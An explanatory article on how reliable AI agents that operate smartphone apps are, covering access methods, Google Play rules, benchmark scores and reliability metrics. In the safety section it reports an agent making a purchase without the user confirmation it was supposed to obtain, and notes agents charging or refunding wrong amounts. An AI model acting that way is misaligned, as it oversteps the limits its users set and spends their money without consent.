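# Reliability requirements for autonomous phone-control agents

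## How phone-control agents work and the two uses considered here

A phone-control agent is an AI system that operates smartphone apps by tapping, swiping and typing on the screen, as a person would. The user states a goal in ordinary language and the agent works out the steps. Because it works from what is on the screen, it can use apps that were not designed to work with agents.

Two groups have reason to want phone-control agents. People whose motor impairments make a touchscreen slow or impossible to use could replace dozens of laborious inputs with one sentence. Software companies could have an agent test their apps overnight. Both uses require a much more reliable agent than a stage demonstration does, because a user with a motor impairment may be unable to correct a wrong tap in time, and nobody is watching an overnight test to notice one.

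### One request, step by step

*Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, Google's help page for the screen-operating feature of its assistant Gemini, gives "Book a ride to the airport" as an example request. A typical agent opens a taxi app and receives a screenshot, often with a list of the type, label and position of each element on the screen. The elements here are a text field labelled "Where to?", a menu button and a map. A language model processes the request and the screen together and proposes one action, in this case tapping the text field. Software on the phone executes the tap, the keyboard appears, and the agent receives a new screenshot. It then proposes typing "airport". The app offers suggestions, the agent taps one, and the app shows car classes and prices. The process continues until only the button that orders the car remains.

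Unlike the earlier taps, that last one cannot be undone with the back button. It is a committing action, like sending a message or making a payment, and Google leaves it to the user in Gemini. Once the car is on its way, the agent marks the task as done and the loop ends. A run is the whole attempt, from request to stop, and a step is a single tap, swipe or text entry within it.

*AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang et al., 2026) describes the same loop as a partially observable decision process. At step t the agent works from a history h_t = Φ(c, o_0…o_t, y_0…y_(t−1)), where c is the request, the o's are the screens so far, the y's are the agent's earlier responses, and Φ is the way a particular agent formats these for its model. Partial observability matters because a screenshot leaves out the apps' databases, the stack of open screens underneath and the files on the phone. When an agent declares a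 ride booked, it is relying on a banner on the screen and can't see whether the taxi company's server has the order.

The simplest agents make one model call per step. Mobile-use, an open-source system from the company Minitap, is at the complex end (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, 2026). It divides the work among five components that each call a language model: one splits the goal into subgoals, one tracks them, one captures the state of the phone, one decides what to do next, and one turns the decision into commands. An early version completed 79.4% of a set of 90 tasks, against 41.7% for a single model with all the extra mechanisms off. It was also slower, taking 281 seconds per task against 137. Performance depended almost entirely on the model in the deciding component. When Favreau and colleagues used a small, cheap model there, success fell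 to 10.0%, but using the same model in all the other components made no measurable difference.

### How an agent gets control of the phone

An ordinary app cannot press buttons in another app, so every agent needs special access. There are roughly four ways to get it, and they differ in who can use them.

The first is the operating system. Google is building an interface for this into Android, and its *Android Computer Control* describes how it works. An assistant that the phone's manufacturer has preloaded, and that holds a privileged permission, requests a session for up to six apps. Android then asks the user for permission. If the user agrees, Android runs the apps on a virtual display in the background, much as when a phone casts to a television, and the assistant operates them there. Only one session can be active at a time. The appeal of working through the screen is that the target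 app needs no changes. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* also gives app makers two ways to bypass the screen. An app can expose individual functions for an agent to call on the phone, or a company can let agents connect to its servers. Where such a connection exists, Gemini uses it in preference to tapping.

The second way for an agent to control a phone is through an accessibility service, a type of Android app that can read the screen and act on other apps. Android provides these services for screen readers and alternative input methods. An agent needs the same capabilities, so an accessibility service is the obvious choice for an independent developer, but Google has largely blocked this use.

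The third is the Android Debug Bridge, or ADB, a developer's tool that lets a computer send commands to a connected phone once the owner has switched on a debugging option. Minitap's system uses ADB, and so does Anthropic's *android mcp*, a connector listed in Anthropic's directory. The connector combines ADB with the accessibility interface and typically takes two to four seconds between actions. ADB works well for testing but is rather impractical for daily use, since it normally requires a computer and someone able to set it up.

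The last way requires no changes to the phone's software. An external device can connect to the phone as a keyboard or mouse, or a small robot can touch the screen, while a camera or video cable supplies the image. This setup provides only the image, without a list of screen elements.

### What Google Play permits

Google's rule on the accessibility interface matters more for disabled users than for testers, and its details are easy to get wrong. Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* prohibits any use of the interface that lets an app "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". That is a fair description of a phone-control agent. Two things remain allowed:

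- Automation that follows a fixed script written by a human, of the form "if X happens, do Y".
- Autonomous behaviour in a verified accessibility tool, as long as the autonomy serves the app's core purpose of assisting people with disabilities.

Google limits the second exception to apps whose primary purpose is supporting disabled people. Switch-based and voice-based input systems qualify. Google's example of an app that does not is a general voice-activated assistant, even if it helps people with motor impairments. The developer has to declare which disabilities the app serves and supply a video of it working.

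Google's main policy text, *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information*, bars developers from requesting the interface for an app that autonomously initiates, plans and executes actions. The exemption for accessibility tools appears instead in the help article, to which the policy refers for guidance, so a developer building an agent for disabled users is relying on that article. When Google previewed the current wording, which took effect on 28 January 2026, it justified the ban by saying that autonomous apps can change settings without permission, get around privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge.

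In practice, a person with a motor impairment and no developer's setup can get an agent on an Android phone either as the assistant the manufacturer preloaded or as a dedicated accessibility app that has passed Google's review. A company with a good general-purpose agent and no deal with a manufacturer has no accessibility route through Google Play, even if its product might be useful to disabled people. The rule barely affects testers, because they can install what they like on their own phones.

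### What is on the market in late 2026

Google has the most visible consumer product. In May 2026, it announced in *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence* (Brooks, 2026) that it would bring a package of AI features, with automation of multi-step tasks listed first, to the latest Samsung Galaxy and Google Pixel phones from the summer. Google had already spent months tuning the automation on the Galaxy S26 and Pixel 10 with popular food and taxi apps. The next tasks Brooks describes are a little more ambitious, such as booking a bike in a spin class, or finding a syllabus in Gmail and putting the required books in a shopping cart.

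The feature was available on narrower terms than the announcement. As of June 2026, Google offered screen automation in beta, in English, to adults in the United States and Korea. It worked with selected apps on the Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26 series, and Google capped daily requests. Gemini works on a virtual phone inside the phone, and the user can watch, stop it or take over. Engadget's *Gemini Intelligence brings app automation to Android* adds that the user must confirm purchases. Shaik (2026) reported a wider selection of apps for Galaxy phones on 13 November, in *Gemini's AI task automation will work with dozens of apps*.

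Google's other project, ARTEMIS, is open source and intended for developers. Legouge (2026), in *Ce projet de Google transforme votre smartphone Android en terrain de jeu*, describes it as a way for outside agents such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex to control a real Android phone. They connect to it through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving AI assistants access to tools. According to IlSoftware.it's *Google ARTEMIS open source*, ARTEMIS installs a small accessibility service on the phone to read the structure of the screen, and switches to UIAutomator2, an older testing tool, if that service stops working. It first looks for an element by its identifier or text, which stay the same when the layout changes, and uses screen coordinates only if those fail. Clubic's *Cette IA de Google utilise votre smartphone Android à votre place* describes two modes. The fast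 mode observes and acts every few seconds. The thorough mode, meant for long scenarios, also makes a plan and checks its work along the way and at the end.

The Chinese company Zhipu AI develops a third family, AutoGLM, and has published an open version of its phone agent that developers can run themselves. AutoGLM-Mobile, a separate, closed model on the public leaderboard for phone agents, has nine billion parameters, which is small for 2026.

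### AndroidWorld and its scores

That leaderboard is for AndroidWorld, the test that nearly all of these developers cite. Google Research and Google DeepMind introduced it in 2024. It consists of 116 tasks in 20 real Android apps, such as calendars, contacts and expense trackers. Each task is a template that the software fills with random dates, names and amounts, so an agent cannot memorise the answers. When the run ends, a program records success or failure by checking the phone itself, for instance whether the right event is now in the calendar. The agent's own report of its work does not affect the result. Human participants scored 80%.

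In the leaderboard snapshot of 9 November 2026 that Favreau and colleagues reproduce, five systems score 100% and ARTEMIS scores 99.1%. AutoGLM-Mobile has the highest score among systems that make one model call per step, at 80.2%. But the developers submitted these scores themselves, nobody independently checked them, and each of the five perfect scores comes from a single trial. According to a note on the leaderboard, the developer of one of those five systems trained its models on AndroidWorld tasks.

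The best-documented score available is a mean success rate of 98.0% (95% confidence interval 96.0% to 99.7%), which Favreau and colleagues reported for Minitap's system. They ran a frozen version three times on each task, with random settings they had declared in advance and never used during development, and the official program scored the results. The system solved 94.0% of the tasks in all three runs. Their comparison table lists 100% for Minitap, which is the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts, while the other systems' figures are for single attempts. Most of the team work at Minitap, and they had refined the system over 27 rounds on the same 116 templates with other settings. On a second benchmark that they kept out of development, a set of short exercises with web forms and buttons, the final system solved about 71%.

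Independent tests produced lower scores than developers reported. Lim and colleagues re-ran several agents on AndroidWorld, and the best, MobileRun, reached 81.9%, compared with the 100% its developers report. FinalRun reached 71.6%, compared with a reported 97.4%. Lim and colleagues ran both agents with Gemini Flash 3.0, whereas MobileRun's perfect score came with GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model. The difference in models probably explains a good part of the gap, but how much can't be determined from the re-runs. Until someone independent repeats the top entries with the models their developers used, 81.9% is the highest independent figure and 98.0% is the highest careful one.

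Even a fully trustworthy AndroidWorld score would cover only 20 apps, with each run starting from a clean state. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) presents an agent that scored 82.6% on AndroidWorld, ahead of Gemini 3.1 at 80.2% in the same comparison, but only 42.0% on its developers' own test, which uses Chinese apps on physical phones. The tasks in that test are different and may well be harder, so the 40-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of moving from an emulator to a phone. It is still a good reason not to assume that an agent will match its benchmark score on somebody's actual phone.

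### The two uses

People with motor impairments can already operate a phone in several ways without the usual touch gestures. With voice control, the user speaks commands such as "tap Confirm" or reads out the number shown next to an item. With switch access, a highlight moves across the items on the screen, and the user presses one or a few buttons to select an item when the highlight reaches it. With eye or head tracking, a camera follows the user's gaze or head to move a pointer, and the user taps by holding still or making a small gesture.

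With all of these methods, the user still performs every step. If a screen holds twenty items and the highlight moves once a second, a selection takes about ten seconds on average. Eight selections take well over a minute, not counting typing and assuming that no press comes too late. An agent would make all eight selections itself. It might not be any quicker, since Minitap's early system needed several minutes per task, but it would spare the user the effort and the precise timing. The user would still need the older access method to answer the agent's questions, approve the order and take over when something goes wrong, so the phone would be hardest to control at the moments when the user's control matters.

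The other use is automated app testing. An automated test puts an app into a known state, performs a series of actions and compares the outcome with the expected result. Developers have long written these tests as fixed scripts, with tools such as Espresso and Appium. With an agent, they write an instruction in plain language instead. An example prompt in CodeKK's copy of the ARTEMIS documentation instructs the agent to get the newest version of an app on the connected phone, log in with a test account, check for unexpected pop-ups and take screenshots of the final page.

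In a nightly test run, a server takes the day's code changes, builds the app, installs it on a few phones or emulators and runs a list of such tests while the developers sleep. In the morning they find a pass or fail for each test, along with a log of the steps and screenshots. AndroidWorld provides a separate program that checks for the right end state, but nightly runs often lack one. Unless the developers write such a check themselves, the agent that tapped through the app also decides whether the app works. A fail may then mean a bug in the app or a wrong tap by the agent, and the developers have to read the log to find out which.

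## What reliability means beyond an average success rate

Leaderboards rank agents by success rate, which is the share of runs that end with the task done. The rate counts every failure equally, whether an agent booking a taxi gives up or sends the car to the wrong address. It also doesn't show whether the failures all come from one difficult app or could happen with any request on any day.

Reliability engineering has an older and stricter concept: the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure, for a stated period and under stated conditions. That works well for a pump. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give three reasons why it doesn't yet work for AI agents. People disagree about what counts as a failure, because an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route. Nobody can list in advance all the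 requests and situations an agent will meet. And the conditions keep shifting as the surrounding software and its users change. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure four aspects of an agent's behaviour, which they derived from safety practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- **Consistency**: whether repeated runs of the same task under the same conditions turn out the same way.
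- **Robustness**: how well performance holds up when the wording, the data formats or the tools change in ways that shouldn't matter.
- **Predictability**: whether the agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- **Safety**: how often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm results when it does.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, add two more for systems that act on the world or keep a memory. One is recoverability, or whether somebody can detect, stop and reverse a failure. The other is governability, or whether people can audit and constrain the system's decisions over time. They also stay closer to the older definition, since they consider a claim of reliability valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. By that standard, "this phone agent is 95% reliable" is incomplete.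 The developer would have to name the apps, their versions, the language and the phone, and say whether a correct booking counts if the agent dismissed a warning while making it.

### Two agents with the same success rate

Suppose two agents both average a 90% success rate across ten tasks. Agent A succeeds 90% of the time on each task, while agent B always succeeds on nine of them and never on the tenth.

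Pass@k is the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in k runs of the same task, and pass^k is the probability that it succeeds in all k. If each run of a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. Researchers then average each measure over the tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues use a third measure, outcome consistency:

C_out = (1/T) Σ_t (2p̂_t − 1)²

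Here T is the number of tasks and p̂_t is the share of runs of task t that succeeded. A task's score is one minus the ratio of the outcomes' variance to the largest possible variance, so it is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if exactly half succeed. With five runs per task, one run that ends differently from the rest lowers the score from 1 to 0.36, and two lower it to 0.04.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
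|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Average pass@5 | 99.999% | 90% |
| Average pass^5 | 59% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

So A scores almost perfectly on pass@5 but rather poorly on pass^5. B's outcome consistency score of 1 means little without its success rate, because an agent that failed every run of every task would also score 1.

A daily user would probably prefer B. After a few failures, they would know that the tenth task doesn't work and do it some other way, and they wouldn't need to check the other nine. With A, every request has a one-in-ten chance of failure, so the user has to watch all of them, which defeats much of the purpose for someone who finds a phone hard to operate. The exception is a user who badly needs the tenth task, which B can't do. If A failed at it once, it would usually succeed on a second try, provided that the first failure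 did no damage and the user noticed it.

A test team has even more reason to choose B. If the ten tasks are nightly tests of a working app, any failure is a false alarm. A produces at least one false alarm on 65% of nights (1 − 0.9^10), and the team can't predict which test will fail. B fails the same test every night, so the team can replace that test with a fixed script and trust the other nine.

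These two agents are the extremes. For any average success rate m, average pass^k lies between m^k, when failures fall evenly on all tasks, and m, when they all fall on tasks the agent never completes. Published values of m and pass^k together therefore indicate how an agent's failures are distributed. Minitap's phone agent averaged 98.0% on AndroidWorld and solved 94.0% of tasks in all three runs, almost exactly the minimum of 0.98³, or 94.1%. On 116 tasks, those figures work out to seven failed runs on seven different tasks, so its few failures seem to be spread evenly, like A's.

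Two runs can also succeed by different routes, and Rabanser and colleagues score this separately as trajectory consistency. They compare the mix of action types in each pair of runs, using one minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. They also compare the order of the actions, using one minus the average edit distance between the sequences. Resource consistency is exp(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation of cost, time or number of calls divided by its mean, averaged over those resources. An everyday user won't care much if the agent reaches the taxi app by another route, but a test team might, because a test that takes a different path each night covers different parts of the app. For uses that benefit from variety, Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving trajectory consistency out of the score.

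### Robustness and predictability

Robustness is a ratio. The tester runs all tasks under normal conditions, runs them again with something changed, and divides the new success rate by the old one, with a ceiling of 1:

R = min(Acc_changed / Acc_0, 1)

An agent whose success rate drops from 80% to 72% when users phrase their requests differently has a prompt robustness of 0.9 (72/80). Rabanser and colleagues calculate the same ratio for faults, such as a server that doesn't answer, and for changes in the environment, such as a different date format. Since the ratio compares averages, an agent that starts failing eight tasks but starts completing eight others still scores 1, so the ratio is best read alongside results for individual tasks.

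Predictability has two main parts. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success. The tester sorts the runs into bins by confidence and calculates

P_cal = 1 − Σ_b (n_b/N) |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

where n_b is the number of runs in bin b, N is the total, ȳ_b is the share of runs in the bin that succeeded, and c̄_b is their mean confidence. An agent that claims 95% confidence every time and succeeds 70% of the time scores 0.75.

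Discrimination is whether the agent is more confident in the runs that succeed than in the ones that fail. The tester pairs every successful run with every failed run and counts the pairs in which the success had the higher confidence:

P_AUROC = (pairs in which the success had higher confidence) / (n_succ × n_fail)

A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. An agent can be well calibrated and have no discrimination. If agent A reports 90% confidence after every run, it is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell which runs to check. Agent B could be perfect on both measures by reporting 100% on nine tasks and 0% on the tenth. Knowing the task doesn't help predict A's failures, so only something that happens during the run could reveal one.

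Rabanser and colleagues measure overall predictability with the Brier score, which is one minus the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome and reflects both parts of predictability. They get all their confidence figures by asking the agent to rate itself from 0 to 100 after it has finished. These ratings are useful for sorting the results of a nightly test run, but they come too late for a taxi order, where the user needs a warning before the agent taps the button. A good score on ratings made afterward doesn't guarantee that the user will get that warning.

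### Why safety stays out of the average

An agent can complete a task and still break a rule on the way. One of the incidents that Rabanser and colleagues cite involved Operator, an OpenAI agent, which made a purchase without the confirmation it was supposed to get from the user. They define the risk from such behaviour as

risk = P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

and the safety score as one minus that risk. A violation is a breach of a rule set in advance, such as changing a booking that the customer never asked to change. Its severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and if a run contains several violations, the worst one counts.

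The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because the worst harm is rare, and averages obscure rare events. For example, an agent that behaves safely in 99% of runs and does something catastrophic in the other 1% has a safety score of 0.99. If safety made up a quarter of the overall score, the catastrophes would lower the total by 0.0025, less than a slight change in how the agent handles typing errors would. They therefore treat safety as a hard constraint, so an agent can't make up for becoming less safe by becoming more consistent.

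The safety score has the same problem, though. An agent that makes a mild mistake in 4% of runs and an agent that makes the worst kind in 1% have the same risk, 0.01. Pan and colleagues, who also multiply frequency by severity, warn that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, which is when a mean is least informative. The scale is also lenient. The judge in the study, OpenAI's GPT-4o, rated errors from 0 to 10, and its instructions described 6 to 8 as high severity, with exposure of personal data as an example. The conversion to weights then treated the same scores as medium, worth 0.5. For a phone agent that can make payments, it would be better to publish the number of violations at each level of severity, without multiplying them by weights.

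### How errors add up over a run

Phone tasks take many steps, so small error rates accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step task without an error in about 82% of runs (0.99^20). To complete 99% of runs without an error, it would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

This popular calculation is somewhat too pessimistic, mainly because an agent can recover from a wrong step. If it opens the wrong menu, it can notice on the next screenshot and go back. If it recovers from half of its wrong steps, the effective error rate falls to 0.5% per step and the success rate over 20 steps rises to 90%. If it recovers from 80% of them, it succeeds in 96% of runs. These recovery rates are illustrative, and the adjusted success rates don't account for the extra steps that recovery takes, each with its own chance of error.

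An agent can't recover from a mistake in a committing action. If the last of the 20 steps is a payment and the agent gets it right 99% of the time, recovery on earlier steps can't raise the success rate above 99%. With 80% recovery on the other 19 steps, the overall success rate is about 95%. The remaining failures are also worse on average than without recovery, because the agent has repaired many of the harmless errors but none of the wrong payments.

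The multiplication also assumes that errors at different steps are independent, but they may cluster, for example in one app with confusing icons. If each of the 20 steps goes wrong in 1% of runs, the share of runs with no error can be anywhere from 80%, if no two errors happen in the same run, to 99%, if they all happen in the same 1% of runs. Assuming independence gives 82%, near the bottom of that range. Pan and colleagues similarly warn that, in systems made of several agents, multiplying the reliabilities of the parts is unjustified without evidence of independence, and that agents built on the same model tend to fail together.

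### What Rabanser and colleagues found in 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and reasoning in several stages. In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent handles customer service by talking to a simulated customer and changing records in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used the remaining 26.

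Each model did each task five times. Where a model allowed it, they set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero. They then repeated the tasks under three kinds of disturbance:

- GPT-4o rewrote each request in five ways to resemble casual typing, with abbreviations, fragments and typing errors.
- Software changed the format of data and the names of fields.
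- Tool calls had a 20% chance of triggering a fault such as a timeout or a server error.

Accuracy rose steadily over roughly two years of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for all models, so even the newest often failed at tasks they had shown they could do. Across runs, the agents chose similar kinds of action but carried them out in different orders.

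Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. That may be right, but the formula probably contributes too, since a weak model that consistently fails gets a high consistency score.

Rewording caused more trouble than technical faults. On GAIA, several models lost substantial accuracy when the same question was phrased casually, while most of the best models on τ-bench handled rewording well. A reworded airline request still leads to a small set of valid actions, but a slightly different reading of an open question can lead an agent to run a completely different web search. Most phone tasks probably fall between these two cases, since an app limits what the agent can do on each screen but the agent can also open the wrong app.

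Scores for faults were close to the maximum, but they mean little because the agent itself had to handle an error in no more than about 2% of calls. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success, before passing the error to the agent (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021).

Calibration improved clearly in recent models, with Anthropic's Claude models ahead. Discrimination improved somewhat on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. Even on τ-bench, discrimination was low. All the models were overconfident there, and for most of them, discarding low-confidence runs worked no better than discarding runs at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The safety results are the most encouraging. Recent models broke far fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most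 common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The study's measures can be applied to phone agents more safely than its results can. Neither benchmark involves a phone. The agents called tools and read text, so the study doesn't cover mistaken taps, pop-ups or slow-loading screens. Developers have also released newer models since, including GPT-6 Astra, the model behind MobileRun's leaderboard score.

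### Why the same agent succeeds once and fails the next time

Repeated runs on desktop computers are closer to phone control, because the agent works from screenshots and uses a mouse and keyboard. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) uses OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks with programs that check the result. From n runs of a task with c successes, it estimates pass^k as C(c,k)/C(n,k), the share of sets of k runs in which every run succeeded. Agent S3, a strong agent running on GPT-5, solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs and about 36% in all ten. It therefore succeeded in some runs and failed in others on roughly 42% of tasks.

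The study considered chance during execution, ambiguous requests and varying plans as possible causes of differences between runs. Removing the randomness from three smaller models' choice of words raised pass^3 from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. The runs still differed after this change. Qwen succeeded in 29.3% of single runs, and its pass^3 would have matched that figure if every run had gone the same way.

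The other experiments used stronger models. The table gives pass^3 for each.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clarified request | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Up to five retries, no specific feedback | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Up to five retries with specific feedback | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
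| Clarified request and a plan refined once | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

Ambiguous requests were a major source of inconsistency. If a user has two contacts named Anna and asks an agent to text Anna, the agent may pick a different one each time. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the requests to spell out what counted as success, the number of tasks solved consistently rose by 48 for GPT-5 and by 22 for Claude. Specific feedback after a failed attempt helped even more, especially for Kimi.

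Phone users shouldn't expect gains of that size. The researchers wrote the clarified requests using the programs that score the tasks, and the simulated user who gave feedback also had access to the scoring. A real user knows which Anna they mean but may not notice that the message went to the wrong Anna, and retrying doesn't unsend it. The results support asking the user before a committing action more strongly than they support retrying afterwards.

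Giving the agent a plan had a less uniform effect. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues started from the clarified requests, drew up a plan for each task from earlier runs, had the agent follow it, and refined it once more. GPT-5 rose from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi from 38.2% to 42.4%, while Claude fell from 67.3% to 66.2%. They suspect that the plans drawn from Claude's runs were incomplete because Claude often solves tasks by writing code, whose effects don't always appear on the screen. They also knew which earlier runs had succeeded, which an agent on somebody's phone often wouldn't.

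Some of the remaining variation comes from the computer. *GUI-HARVEST* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) ran 361 OSWorld tasks three times with each of six models to develop a method for automatically improving the software around a model. Depending on the model, between 11.8% and 20.4% of tasks scored zero in one run and above zero in another. The rate was 12.4% for GPT-5. OpenCUA-32B, one of the weakest of the six, had the lowest rate, so a low rate can also mean that an agent fails consistently.

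Yang and colleagues restored the computer to the same clean state before every run, but even the first screenshots differed. The clock showed a later time, a notification had appeared, or the cursor was at a different point in its animation. Each screenshot affects the model's next action, and that action affects the next screenshot, so a trivial difference can grow. In one example, two runs matched for four steps, diverged at the fifth, and ended with opposite scores. Phones also have clocks, notifications and loading delays, so resetting the phone before each nightly test probably won't make an agent take exactly the same actions every time.

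### Whether greater capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability is worth measuring separately from accuracy unless an agent succeeds every time. An agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully claim full confidence, so building more capable models would make separate measurement unnecessary only if they reached 100%. Below that, two models with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, and a developer can debug or block off a fixed set of failures much more easily than random ones. Rabanser and colleagues also expect researchers to keep designing harder benchmarks, which will keep models well short of perfect.

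The point about equal accuracy is right, as agents A and B show, but the point about harder benchmarks is weaker for phones. Somebody with ten regular errands needs an agent that is nearly perfect at those ten, and the difficulty of next year's benchmark doesn't matter to them. For a fixed set of tasks, greater capability does bring consistency. At an average success rate of 99%, pass^5 is at least 95%, and at 99.9% it is at least 99.5%. Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy, which is a bit strong. For an agent that is equally good at every task, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², which rises from 0.64 to 0.96 as the success rate goes from 90% to 99%.

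The objection is much less convincing for the other three dimensions. In the desktop experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest success rate of the three stronger models, and its rate also fell the most after cosmetic changes to the screen, although it had the furthest to fall. On GAIA, models became more accurate without getting better at distinguishing their failures from their successes. A 99% success rate also doesn't show whether an agent does nothing in the remaining 1% of runs or pays the wrong person.

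Reliability matters more when nobody checks the agent's work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point to coding assistants, which became popular despite their imperfect reliability because programmers review their output. Nobody reviews a nightly test run until the morning, and a phone user can act as a reviewer only if they can follow the screen and step in quickly enough.

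## How phone agents fail in measured tests

Anyone who reviews an agent's work needs to know what mistakes it makes, but AndroidWorld scores show little about them. An agent that visits four wrong screens first gets the same result as one that goes straight to the right screen. In 2026, several groups of researchers recorded what agents did while attempting tasks. The success rates from these tests aren't comparable, because the apps, tasks and models differ too much. For example, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model, completed 10% to 15% of tasks in one test and 49% in another.

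### Detours and loops in successful runs

In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on physical Android phones, using 169 tasks in ten apps, most of them Chinese. Their benchmark, GraceBench, represents each app as a graph in which nodes are screens and edges are actions that lead from one screen to another. An AI agent explored the apps to collect these transitions, and the researchers then reviewed the graphs by hand. Together the ten graphs have 2,909 screens and 3,116 transitions.

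For each task, the researchers marked the part of the graph that leads from the starting screen to the goal, including alternative routes. If the task were to open a saved place in a map app, one valid route might go through the user's profile and another through the search page. While an agent works, GraceBench films the screen and cuts the video into one clip per action. A model then matches the screens before and after the action to nodes in the graph and labels the step:

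- On path, if it follows a valid route.
- Stagnation, if nothing meaningful changes.
- Deviation, if it leaves the valid routes.
- Recovery, if it returns to one.

Each model tried every task once with a short statement of the goal and once with step-by-step directions, for 3,718 runs in all. The table gives results for six of the models with the short statement.

| Model | Success rate | Steps that deviated | Deviations the agent recovered from | Recovery score |
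|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.9% | 18.6% | 58.1% | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 62.7% | 13.0% | 70.7% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.7% | 27.5% | 59.7% | 0.49 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 37.9% | 21.4% | 85.8% | 0.72 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 15.4% | 50.9% | 80.0% | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 12.4% | 46.5% | 61.5% | 0.46 |

The recovery score also depends on speed. A deviation earns 1 if the agent is back on a valid route one step later, 1/2 after two steps, 1/3 after three, and 0 if it never returns. A model's score is the average over all its deviations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate of the eleven models and the lowest recovery score, with both kinds of instruction.

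GPT-5.6 Sol's low recovery score doesn't necessarily mean it is bad at recovering. It strayed much less often than UI-TARS, so its score rests on fewer deviations, though Zhang and colleagues don't report how many. A strong agent probably also avoids easy mistakes, and those it still makes may be harder to recover from. An agent that keeps opening the wrong menu and pressing "back" would get an excellent recovery score. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored only 0.004 lower than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

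The limit of 15 actions per run further distorts the measurement of recovery. The reference routes average seven actions, but the longest takes 15, counting the app launch, so a single detour on that route uses up any slack. An agent that strays on its fourteenth action has only one left and can hardly recover.

Human reviewers checked 3,487 steps without seeing the model's labels, and Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.87 for loops, 0.80 for deviations and 0.77 for recoveries, so the recovery labels are the least dependable. The audit didn't cover the judgements of whether a run succeeded.

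Pooled over all the models, 51% of successful runs contained a deviation or a loop. This figure is approximate because one wrongly labelled step can make a clean run look unstable, and an agent could lose marks for taking a legitimate route missing from the graph. But the labels would have to be much less accurate than the audit suggests for the problem to disappear.

Loops occurred in 65% of failed runs, compared with 21% to 27% of successful ones. Among comparable runs, agents that got back on track within three steps of their first deviation completed 26% of tasks, while the others completed 13%. Some of that difference may arise because the agents that recovered quickly had made mistakes that were easier to fix. Even among runs that recovered from every deviation, only 31% succeeded.

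Step-by-step directions reduced deviations by about five percentage points but made no clear difference to success. Agents succeeded 639 times with them and 655 times with the short version. Clarified requests did help in the desktop experiments by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, perhaps because they described the goal more precisely, whereas the GraceBench directions described the steps for reaching it.

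Testers often collect loading times, logs and resource use during a run, and the extra screens from a detour contaminate all of these. For a phone user, the danger is a detour that ends in a committing action. GraceBench excludes payments, orders and permission changes from its tasks, so it can't be used to estimate how often that would happen.

### The same request on different people's phones

A phone holds its owner's chats, orders and playlists, so the same request from two people presents an agent with different screens. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (Park, Shim and Gong, 2026) introduces PAIR, a system for measuring the effect of these differences. PAIR takes a fictional user's profile, picks the posts, songs, places and other items that best match the user's interests, and loads them into simulated versions of ten apps. Most of the lists have 20 items.

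The researchers set up ten users and gave each the same 30 task templates in four variants. The target was either an item every user had or one from the user's own content, and the request either named the target or described it. For instance, an agent might have to find a post by its exact title or from the description "a gardening post seeking flower ideas".

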